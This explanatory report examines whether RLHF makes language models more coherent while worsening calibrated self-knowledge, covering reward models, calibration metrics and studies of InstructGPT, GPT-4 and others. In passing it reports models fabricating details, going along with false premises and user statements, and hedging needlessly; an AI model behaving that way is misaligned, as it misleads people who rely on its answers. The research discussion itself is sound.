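# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models coherent at the cost of knowing what they do not know?

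## What do RLHF, coherence and calibrated self-knowledge mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use it as one step in turning a program that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely turn out to be true. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found that chat models tend to give clearer and more helpful answers than the text predictors they are built from, but that the chat models' confidence is often a poorer guide to whether an answer is right.

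Calibration matters because most people who ask a model about a drug dose or a court ruling cannot check the reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not equally useful if one signals doubt about its wrong answers and the other gives every answer in the same tone.

### One question through the training pipeline

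A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation correctly starts with George W. Bush, but then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. This is a reasonable prediction of what a web page might contain after those words. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, replies in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and served from January 2001 to January 2009. Both outputs contain the correct answer, but the further training changed the text around it.

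In the classic method, that further training starts with imitation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them write example answers. The resulting dataset covered about 13,000 prompts. For the question about 2006, a contractor might write that George W. Bush was president. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model so that each token of that answer becomes more probable after that prompt. The calculation is the same as in ordinary text prediction, except that it scores only the answer.

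Judging answers is easier than writing good ones, which is slow. So the SFT model now generates several answers to one prompt, and a contractor ranks them. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. On the 2006 question, one answer might name Bush and give his dates, another might give only his surname, and another might name Bill Clinton in a well-written paragraph. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so their recorded preferences are noisy.

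A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The difference between two such numbers determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

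Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability for the choices people really made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the contractor preferred the answer with Bush's dates to the bare surname, and the reward model scores them 2 and 0. The predicted probability of that preference is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13, and training would raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2 has no meaning on its own.

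The loss records which answer somebody preferred, but has no term for whether the answer was true or how probable the model had made it. Truth affects training only to the extent that labellers spot errors and mark them down. Ouyang and colleagues gave helpfulness priority in the training data, and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The model receives a fresh prompt and writes a whole answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left to itself, this process would drift towards whatever odd text happens to score well. The training therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

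$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the SFT model gave it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. If PPO raises an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer needs about 0.14 of extra reward to offset the penalty. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the answers varied, whereas maximizing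 reward alone could collapse them onto one high-scoring reply.

PPO changes the same probabilities that researchers use to measure how sure a model is. In a base model, these probabilities are predictions about text. After RLHF, they also reflect which answers earn reward, and nothing in the procedure requires the rewarded answers to match the text predictions.

### Why "post-training" and "RLHF" are different things

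Post-training is all the training that follows text prediction, and RLHF is one part of it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a sampling loop. To do this, it uses the known formula for the optimum of the penalised objective above. Many papers count DPO as a form of RLHF because it uses the same comparisons and objective. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tülu 3*, differs from RLHF because it uses no human preferences. The model receives a reward only when a program confirms that its answer is correct, as it can for a sum with a known result.

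Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, DPO on about a million preference pairs and RLVR on roughly ten thousand prompts, and its developers released the model from each stage. The stages had different effects. At the largest size, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a head-to-head test of chat answers, from 30.4 to 49.8, while the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, barely changed (55.7 to 55.4). RLVR then raised the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 59.9 to 67.3.

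Human preferences are less central to newer training recipes, and Lambert writes that "RLHF is now just one piece of post-training". The training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used preference-based reward models only in the last of four stages. Some developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and then train one final model to reproduce their behaviour. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

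This distinction affects what an experiment can show. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with their "instruction-tuned" versions, so any difference it finds is the combined effect of everything the developers did in between. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares models just before and just after PPO or DPO, so its results are evidence about the preference stage in particular.

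### Coherence and self-knowledge

Coherence here means the extent to which an answer is fluent, intelligible, consistent and responsive to the request. Paid raters used a similar definition for *HelpSteer* (2023), a collection of human ratings of model answers. They scored how "lucid, cogent, and self-consistent" a response was, and scored correctness separately. A paragraph that wrongly names Clinton as president in 2006 can be perfectly coherent, while the base model's ramble about Florida and the calendar is incoherent even though it opens with the right name. Coherence also has a meaning in probability theory, where degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, but this report does not use the word that way.

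Ratings support the distinction between coherence and correctness. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), raters' overall judgement of helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness but only 0.50 with coherence. This suggests that human feedback rewards more than smooth prose. However, the correlation with coherence may be weaker partly because most answers by then were coherent, so coherence scores varied little. Correctness scores in such data also reflect what raters believed to be correct, and raters can be wrong.

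Self-knowledge means a model's ability to tell, and report, which of its answers are likely to be right. The term does not imply consciousness or introspection. Honesty is a plainer term, but Ouyang and colleagues explain that measuring it would require comparing a model's output with its beliefs, which they saw no way to infer. They instead measured whether the model's statements were true. Calibration also avoids this problem, because it requires only a confidence for each answer and a record of whether the answer was right.

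Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguish two kinds of self-knowledge. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct after seeing that answer. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it assigns to answering a question correctly before any answer is proposed. They warn that a model could estimate P(IK) well by learning which questions are hard for everybody, without detecting gaps in its own knowledge, a concern that also applies beyond P(IK).

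### Three channels

A model's self-knowledge can show in the probabilities it assigns to its answers, the confidence it states, or how readily it says "I don't know". Researchers often write as if these were the same.

Token probabilities exist whether or not anyone asks for them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

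$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{token}_1)\times P(\text{token}_2 \text{ after token}_1)\times \cdots \times P(\text{token}_T \text{ after all the others})$$

This creates two problems. First, longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, and ten give 0.35, though the model was equally confident at every step. Researchers often correct for this by taking the $T$-th root, which gives 0.9 in both cases. Second, different wordings of the same answer, such as "Bush", "George W. Bush" and "the younger Bush", split its probability between them. For this reason, much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where each option has a single letter and researchers can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly. P(True), the probability of the token "True" after a question about whether an answer is correct, also belongs to this channel.

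Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Leng and colleagues ask for a score from 0 to 10. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask for a percentage in one test and a choice of seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", in another. They convert the phrases to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The method works on almost any task, but the answer can shift with the wording of the prompt. It also mixes two abilities, since a model could have good information about its own errors but express it badly.

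Abstention is declining to answer. Most readers rely on abstention, hedging and expressions of doubt to judge a model's confidence, because a chat window does not display token probabilities. Whether a model abstains depends on both its confidence and the threshold below which it declines, and training can move the threshold without changing the confidence. A model that never says "I don't know" may therefore still have well-calibrated token probabilities. If a model hedges every sentence, readers cannot use the hedges to tell which claims are more doubtful.

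### Measuring confidence against accuracy

The commonest measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers twenty questions, ten at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15.

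Now suppose the model gives 60% confidence for all twenty answers. Twelve are right, which is exactly 60%, so the ECE falls to zero, a perfect score. But because the model's confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, nobody could use it to decide which to check.

The missing quality is discrimination, and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The uniform 60% scores 0.5. So does the original mixture of 90% and 60%, because its two groups were equally accurate and the higher confidence did not indicate which answers were right.

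The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which simplifies to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The last term does not depend on $p$, so the expected penalty is lowest only when $p = q$.

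Two further cases complete the picture. In every row of this table the model gets twelve of twenty answers right.

| Confidence stated | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for ten, 60% for ten | 6 and 6 | 0.150 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all twenty | 12 | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 90% for ten, 30% for ten | 9 and 3 | 0.000 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
| 99% for ten, 80% for ten | 9 and 3 | 0.295 | 0.279 | 0.81 |

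The model that assigns confidences of 99% and 80% is badly overconfident and has the worst ECE of the four, but it separates its answers as well as the model that assigns 90% and 30%. Anyone with a record of its past performance could convert 99% to 90% and 80% to 30% and obtain calibrated confidences. The uniform 60% is perfectly calibrated, but no conversion could make it separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones. A rise in ECE after training may therefore mean that a model's confidence has become inflated or that it no longer carries information, and ECE alone cannot distinguish the two.

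Comparing ECE figures within a study is much safer than comparing them across studies, because papers calculate ECE differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins and count only the model's top choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and count all four options of every question.

### When the channels disagree

A model can be well calibrated in one channel and poorly calibrated in another. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of questions. The confidence these models stated was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

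The advantage does not always hold. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities in seven models on a multiple-choice exam. In African languages, stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429, while in English the two were about equal.

Token probabilities can also separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence barely separated them, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, while rescaled token probabilities reached 0.63 to 0.75. Each measure still helped predict when a model would abstain after controlling for the other, so stated confidence carried some information that the token probabilities did not. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) likewise finds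 that the confidence measures are only partly correlated. It also finds that, for every combination of model and dataset, the models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong.

So "chat models are overconfident" is an incomplete statement until it names a channel and a measure.

### The claim, taken apart

The idea that RLHF makes models coherent at the cost of knowing what they do not know combines four claims, and each could be true even if the next were false.

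One claim is that RLHF increases coherence. Raters can test this by comparing answers from before and after the preference stage, provided they judge coherence separately from length and correctness.

Another possibility is that calibration falls. The best-known evidence is a pair of plots OpenAI published in 2023, showing GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Few developers have published similar evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. If calibration does fall, discrimination may not fall with it, because a model whose confidence is merely inflated can still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

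To show that RLHF is the cause, a comparison has to isolate the preference stage. A gap between a base model and a chat model is not enough, since SFT, RLVR or the chat format might be responsible. A persuasive account would also identify whether the damage comes from the raters' tastes, the reward model's errors, or maximising any reward at all.

The last claim, that developers cannot make models coherent without losing calibrated self-knowledge, is the strongest. Training could improve answers and harm calibration at the same time without the harm being necessary for the improvement. A single training method that kept answers as coherent while leaving calibration and discrimination intact would refute the claim, even if every RLHF model so far had been worse calibrated than its base model.

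## How does RLHF make a model's answers more coherent?

The classic evidence that RLHF increases coherence comes from InstructGPT, the family of models that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3.

### What a base model does with a request

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of InstructGPT, compares how GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 wrote more requests, as if continuing a list of exercises, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth for everyone to see.

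Ouyang and colleagues printed more samples. One prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 produced three new and slightly wrong definitions, each followed by the same instruction to use the word in a sentence. Another prompt asked what causes the "anxiety lump" in the chest. GPT-3 started to answer, then drifted into a health article with headings and a list of causes that included financial problems. A third prompt gave a news report on unemployment and asked for one positive and one negative trend. GPT-3 just continued the report, adding statistics and a quotation from an economist that were not in the passage.

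Prompting alone makes GPT-3's answers somewhat more coherent. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for an introductory text that would put GPT-3 into an "instruction-following" mode, and labellers rated the resulting answers well above those it gave without one. GPT-3 could evidently write a coherent answer when the text before it made an answer likely to come next. OpenAI describes the later training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. That training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original text prediction, which left little opportunity to teach the model new facts.

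SFT makes this change permanent. After training on thousands of requests followed by answers, the model answers requests without an introductory text. RLHF then changes which of the possible answers the model tends to give.

### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and tested them on requests from customers whose prompts were not used in training. Labellers judged which model's output was better for the same request. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had its introductory text. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

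The test requests came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers repeated the comparison on requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, also preferred them.

These win rates combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. To isolate the effect of RLHF, InstructGPT can be compared with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which it beat about 73% of the time. Labellers therefore judged that RLHF improved answers beyond what imitation had achieved. It is less clear how much of the improvement was in coherence, because the labelling instructions included clear language and avoiding rambling or repetition under "helpful", along with answering the question the user meant to ask. Labellers also recorded that InstructGPT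 followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. About 57% of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming and only about 18% were for classification or question answering, so the win rates depend more on writing than on factual recall.

The hallucination rates do not follow the same order as the preference ratings. Here, hallucination means adding information that is not in the source text when a task, such as summarization, should use only that text. OpenAI gives a rate of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT models and 17.2% for InstructGPT, averaged over model sizes. The paper puts InstructGPT at 21%, and neither document explains the difference. InstructGPT hallucinated more than twice as often as the SFT models, so some later accounts are correct in that comparison when they say that RLHF made hallucination worse. However, InstructGPT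 still hallucinated at most about half as often as GPT-3.

GPT-3's rate is probably high partly because it tends to continue the document, as it did with the unemployment report. InstructGPT could also add things, as it did when writing a shopping list from a recipe that gave no amounts for most of its ingredients. The labeller's example answer just named nine ingredients, while InstructGPT specified eight zucchini, a pound of beef and eight ounces of mushrooms. Its list looks more useful than the labeller's, but the recipe does not support those quantities.

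Answer length may explain some of the gap in hallucination rates between SFT and RLHF. Contractors wrote most of the SFT prompts, and half of their example answers to those prompts were no longer than 18 tokens. Labellers marked whether each output contained made-up information, so a model that imitates very short answers has fewer chances to make something up. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their SFT model was writing very short or degenerate responses, but they did not report hallucination rates adjusted for length.

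### Why a score for the whole answer helps

SFT scores a model one token at a time. For an example answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example, given the tokens before it. Suppose the example says that Bush "served" until 2009, and the model gives "served" a probability of 0.5 because it gives the other half to "governed". The loss for that token is 0.69. Now suppose the model gives "Bush" a probability of 0.5 because it gives the other half to "Clinton". The loss is again 0.69, although one alternative is harmless and the other makes the answer false. Lecture slides from Stanford list this among the limits of imitation, along with the fact that open-ended tasks have no single right answer to imitate.

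Another problem is that the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ in the formula always come from the human's answer. During SFT, the model learns to continue good text but gets no direct practice in recovering from its own slips. When it later writes its own answer, it has to continue whatever it has just written, including any slip. If each token had an independent 1% chance of introducing a slip, an 18-token answer would avoid one 83% of the time, but a 100-token answer only 37% of the time.

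Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model itself has written. In its simplest form, each update changes the model's weights in the direction

$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the complete answer, $b$ is a typical score for that prompt, and $\nabla$ marks the direction of change that would make each token more probable. Training makes the whole answer more probable if it scores above $b$ and less probable if it scores below. PPO refines this by estimating which tokens contributed more to the score, but the score still depends on the entire answer.

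RLHF can make answers more consistent because raters judge the whole answer, and finding a contradiction requires comparing two sentences. If an answer says early on that Bush took office in 2001 and near the end that he took office in 2005, each sentence may be quite probable given the words before it. A rater who reads both will mark the answer down, and the reward model can learn to do the same. The same applies to repetition and drift. The third copy of a sentence is easy to predict from the first two, but the complete answer is obviously bad. RLHF can lower the probability of these failures whenever the model produces them in training, whereas supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the good examples.

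The InstructGPT experiments provide some evidence that a model's answers can improve while it gets worse at predicting a human's exact words. After one pass through the example answers, the SFT models started to get worse at predicting the tokens of examples they had not seen. Yet further passes continued to improve both the reward model's scores and the human ratings, and Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes.

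### Consistency across attempts

PPO scores each answer separately, so it doesn't directly reward a model for giving the same answer twice. Post-trained models still behave more uniformly over repeated attempts because training concentrates probability on fewer ways of responding, an effect called sharpening. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharpening affects success on practical tasks.

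They compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions. The models came from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families and had between 3 and 35 billion effective parameters. Each attempted three sets of tasks that involve calling software tools over several steps, such as finding and buying a product in a simulated web shop. The models had up to 128 independent attempts at each task. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a task in one attempt, then

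$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{consistency} = p^k$$

where coverage is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and consistency is the chance that all of them do. Imagine a model that solves every task with probability 0.3. It succeeds on 30% of first attempts, but within ten attempts it solves about 97% of the tasks at least once, and it almost never succeeds ten times out of ten. Another model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. It gets 50% on the first attempt, 50% coverage and 50% consistency, however often it tries.

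Real post-training moves models from something like the first pattern towards the second. The clearest case is Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters in the web shop:

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The post-trained model was much more likely to succeed on any one attempt, but with 128 attempts at each task, the base model solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the post-trained model. Larger base models needed fewer attempts to match their post-trained versions. In the web shop, the largest Gemma 4 base model needed about three attempts, while the smallest was still behind after 128.

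Oh and colleagues summarise the effect in a "sharpening tax", which compares how much the base and post-trained models gain from retrying after an initial failure. With 128 attempts, the base model gained more in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and task set. A larger gain does not always mean the base model solved more tasks in the end, since the post-trained model may need fewer retries to reach its limit.

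The researchers gave the base models a simple set of instructions and interpreted their tool calls more leniently. Across eight base models, this raised the success rate on one task set from 5.6% to 15.6% with a single attempt, and from 15.2% to 49.1% with 32 attempts. Part of the base models' apparent weakness came from the format, as with GPT-3's introductory text. The researchers tested the post-trained models with each benchmark's standard set-up, because the changes made those models perform worse, and switched off their extended reasoning mode.

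For most users, the first attempt is what counts. High coverage is useful only to people who can run a task many times and recognise a correct result, for instance by testing a program. But consistency can mislead people who ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign of reliability, because they rely on variation to reveal doubt. Post-training reduced that variation by turning occasional success into steady success in some cases and steady failure in others, as the 44% in the table shows. The study measured only success and failure, so it does not establish how often a failing model repeated the same mistake.

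The developers of these models have not published their full training recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Oh and colleagues took an already post-trained Qwen model and trained it with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where success depends on the state of the game rather than human judgment. Success on a single attempt rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but coverage over 128 attempts fell from 76.6% to 55.0%, so this trade-off can occur even when the reward does not come from human preferences. The researchers then made the model's choices more random during training on puzzles it usually failed, and less random on easy ones. This variant reached 61.1% on a single attempt and 69.7% coverage, so much of the lost variety was avoidable, at least on this task.

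### Coherent answers and true answers

An answer can become much more coherent without being true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced a garbled series of questions and answers about enlightenment and smelly feet. InstructGPT wrote an orderly paragraph about what "some experts believe", including the idea that eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. It ended by noting that there was no hard scientific evidence, but never rejected the premise. Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate a weakness, so the example does not show how common such answers were.

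InstructGPT also sometimes hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that this happened because they had instructed labellers to reward "epistemic humility". If so, training had taught the model to hedge regardless of how hard the question was, because labellers rated hedged answers well.

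The usual test of truthfulness in this literature is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. A model that predicts common text is at a disadvantage here, because the false answer is often the familiar one. Ouyang and colleagues had models write short answers, and automatic graders judged whether each was true and whether it was also informative. They ran the test once with plain questions and once with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models:

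| Model | True, plain questions | True and informative, plain questions | True, told to decline if unsure | True and informative, told to decline if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| PPO | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| PPO with ordinary text prediction mixed in | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

RLHF produced a large gain on plain questions, but SFT did not. The SFT model scored 85.2% when instructed to decline, mostly by giving uninformative replies, which count as true. The last row is OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, which adds text prediction to limit losses on other benchmarks. With the instruction to decline, it did much worse than PPO alone, so even changing the recipe within RLHF can greatly affect truthfulness.

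OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides similar evidence. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but it improved greatly after RLHF. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks, rather than choosing the familiar saying that you can't. A broad increase in knowledge probably doesn't explain the gain, because the base and RLHF models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. More likely, training made the model less inclined to pick a statement because it is common. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain could also come from familiarity with the test. The model's calibration got worse after post-training, so truthfulness and calibration can move in opposite directions.

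Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the reverse effect on truthfulness. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer, on about 100,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They first applied SFT to each model using the preferred responses, then applied PPO and DPO separately. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. This seems to be a relative figure, such as a fall from 40% to 30%, since the paper's other averages are relative. Most of the loss occurred during SFT, before any preference training.

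Li and colleagues also found that the models became better at recognising immoral actions, with the share they missed falling from 56.8% to about 40%. The models also became far more likely to agree with stereotyped statements about groups of people, again mostly after SFT. The researchers attribute this to general-purpose helpfulness data, which they say makes a model more inclined to go along with what a user says. This tendency could also lower TruthfulQA scores, because the wrong options on that test are things that many people say.

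Both this test and OpenAI's used multiple choice, so the format alone cannot explain the opposite results. The models differ greatly in ability, and a small model may lack the knowledge to reject a misconception however it is trained. The training data also differs. In the public dataset, a language model wrote the responses and people chose the better of two. The chosen response could still be false, and SFT then trained the model to imitate it. OpenAI wrote its own labelling instructions and has not published GPT-4's post-training data. Li and colleagues expected their findings to extend to larger models, but GPT-4 is a counterexample for truthfulness, at least with OpenAI's data. Neither study varied model size and training data separately, so it is unclear from these results which matters more.

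## Why would a model trained only to predict text know what it does not know?

RLHF can damage a model's calibration only if the base model was calibrated. Any calibration a base model has comes from how training scores its predictions, since nobody trains it to report how sure it is.

### The log-loss argument

Text prediction uses the same loss as SFT, which is $-\log p$ for each token, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. This is called log loss. Suppose a question appears in many comparable texts, and the answer that follows is A in 80% of them and B in the rest. A model that gives A probability $p$ and B probability $1-p$ has an average loss of

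$$L(p) = -0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.8/p + 0.2/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = 0.8$. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the minimum. The average loss is 0.50 at $p=0.8$, 0.69 at $p=0.5$ and 0.93 at $p=0.99$. Overconfidence raises the average loss because a model that gives A a probability of 99% has a loss of 4.6 whenever the answer is B.

The same holds for any number of possible tokens. Let $q_i$ be the true frequency of token $i$ and $p_i$ the model's probability for it. Because $\log x \ge 1 - 1/x$, the extra loss from predicting $p$ instead of $q$ is

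$$\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\Big(1-\frac{p_i}{q_i}\Big) = \sum_i q_i - \sum_i p_i = 0$$

with equality only when every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

Real training never reaches the lowest possible loss, and *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can harm calibration. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve by minimising log loss, but it can still be badly calibrated if the true probabilities do not follow such a curve.

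A model can be calibrated without reaching the lowest possible loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing its outputs with other numbers would lower its loss. Suppose a model gives 90% to a large set of predictions, of which only 70% come true. Replacing each 90% with 70% would cut the average loss on them from 0.76 to 0.61. A large network can easily represent this correction, so training has probably already found it, though this is a plausible assumption rather than a theorem. The assumption fits the history of image classifiers, many of which became overconfident after developers trained them repeatedly on small datasets. Language models, by contrast, usually learn from so much text that improvements on the training data carry over to new text.

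### Calibration about text and calibration about truth

The 80% in this example is a frequency in text. If 80% of the pages that answer a question repeat a misconception, the model minimizes its loss by giving that misconception a probability of 80%. It is then perfectly calibrated to the text but poorly calibrated to the facts. The two kinds of calibration agree only where what people write is mostly true. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of base models do not separate "the truth" from "what humans say".

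The argument also concerns tokens, and a token is a whole answer only in special cases, such as a letter in a multiple-choice exam. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish. The log loss of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' log losses, as *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains, so the argument also applies to complete strings. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, and the argument so far does not guarantee that their combined probability matches how often Paris is right.

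### What Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. They first gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read the probability of each letter. On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the biggest model was well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size, and also when the prompt included five solved questions. Large models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, whose options include popular misconceptions. Listing the true answer beside the misconception may have helped.

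These results depended on the question format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option instead of giving its letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely. Twenty solved examples did not fix this. A model can pick among listed answers just by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it must judge whether each one is true.

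P(True) tests that judgement directly. It is the probability the model gives to "True" when shown its own answer with the options "True" and "False". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved calibration much more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the model already had much of the relevant information and mainly learned from the examples how to use the scale. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, though less for code and multi-step mathematics than for short answers.

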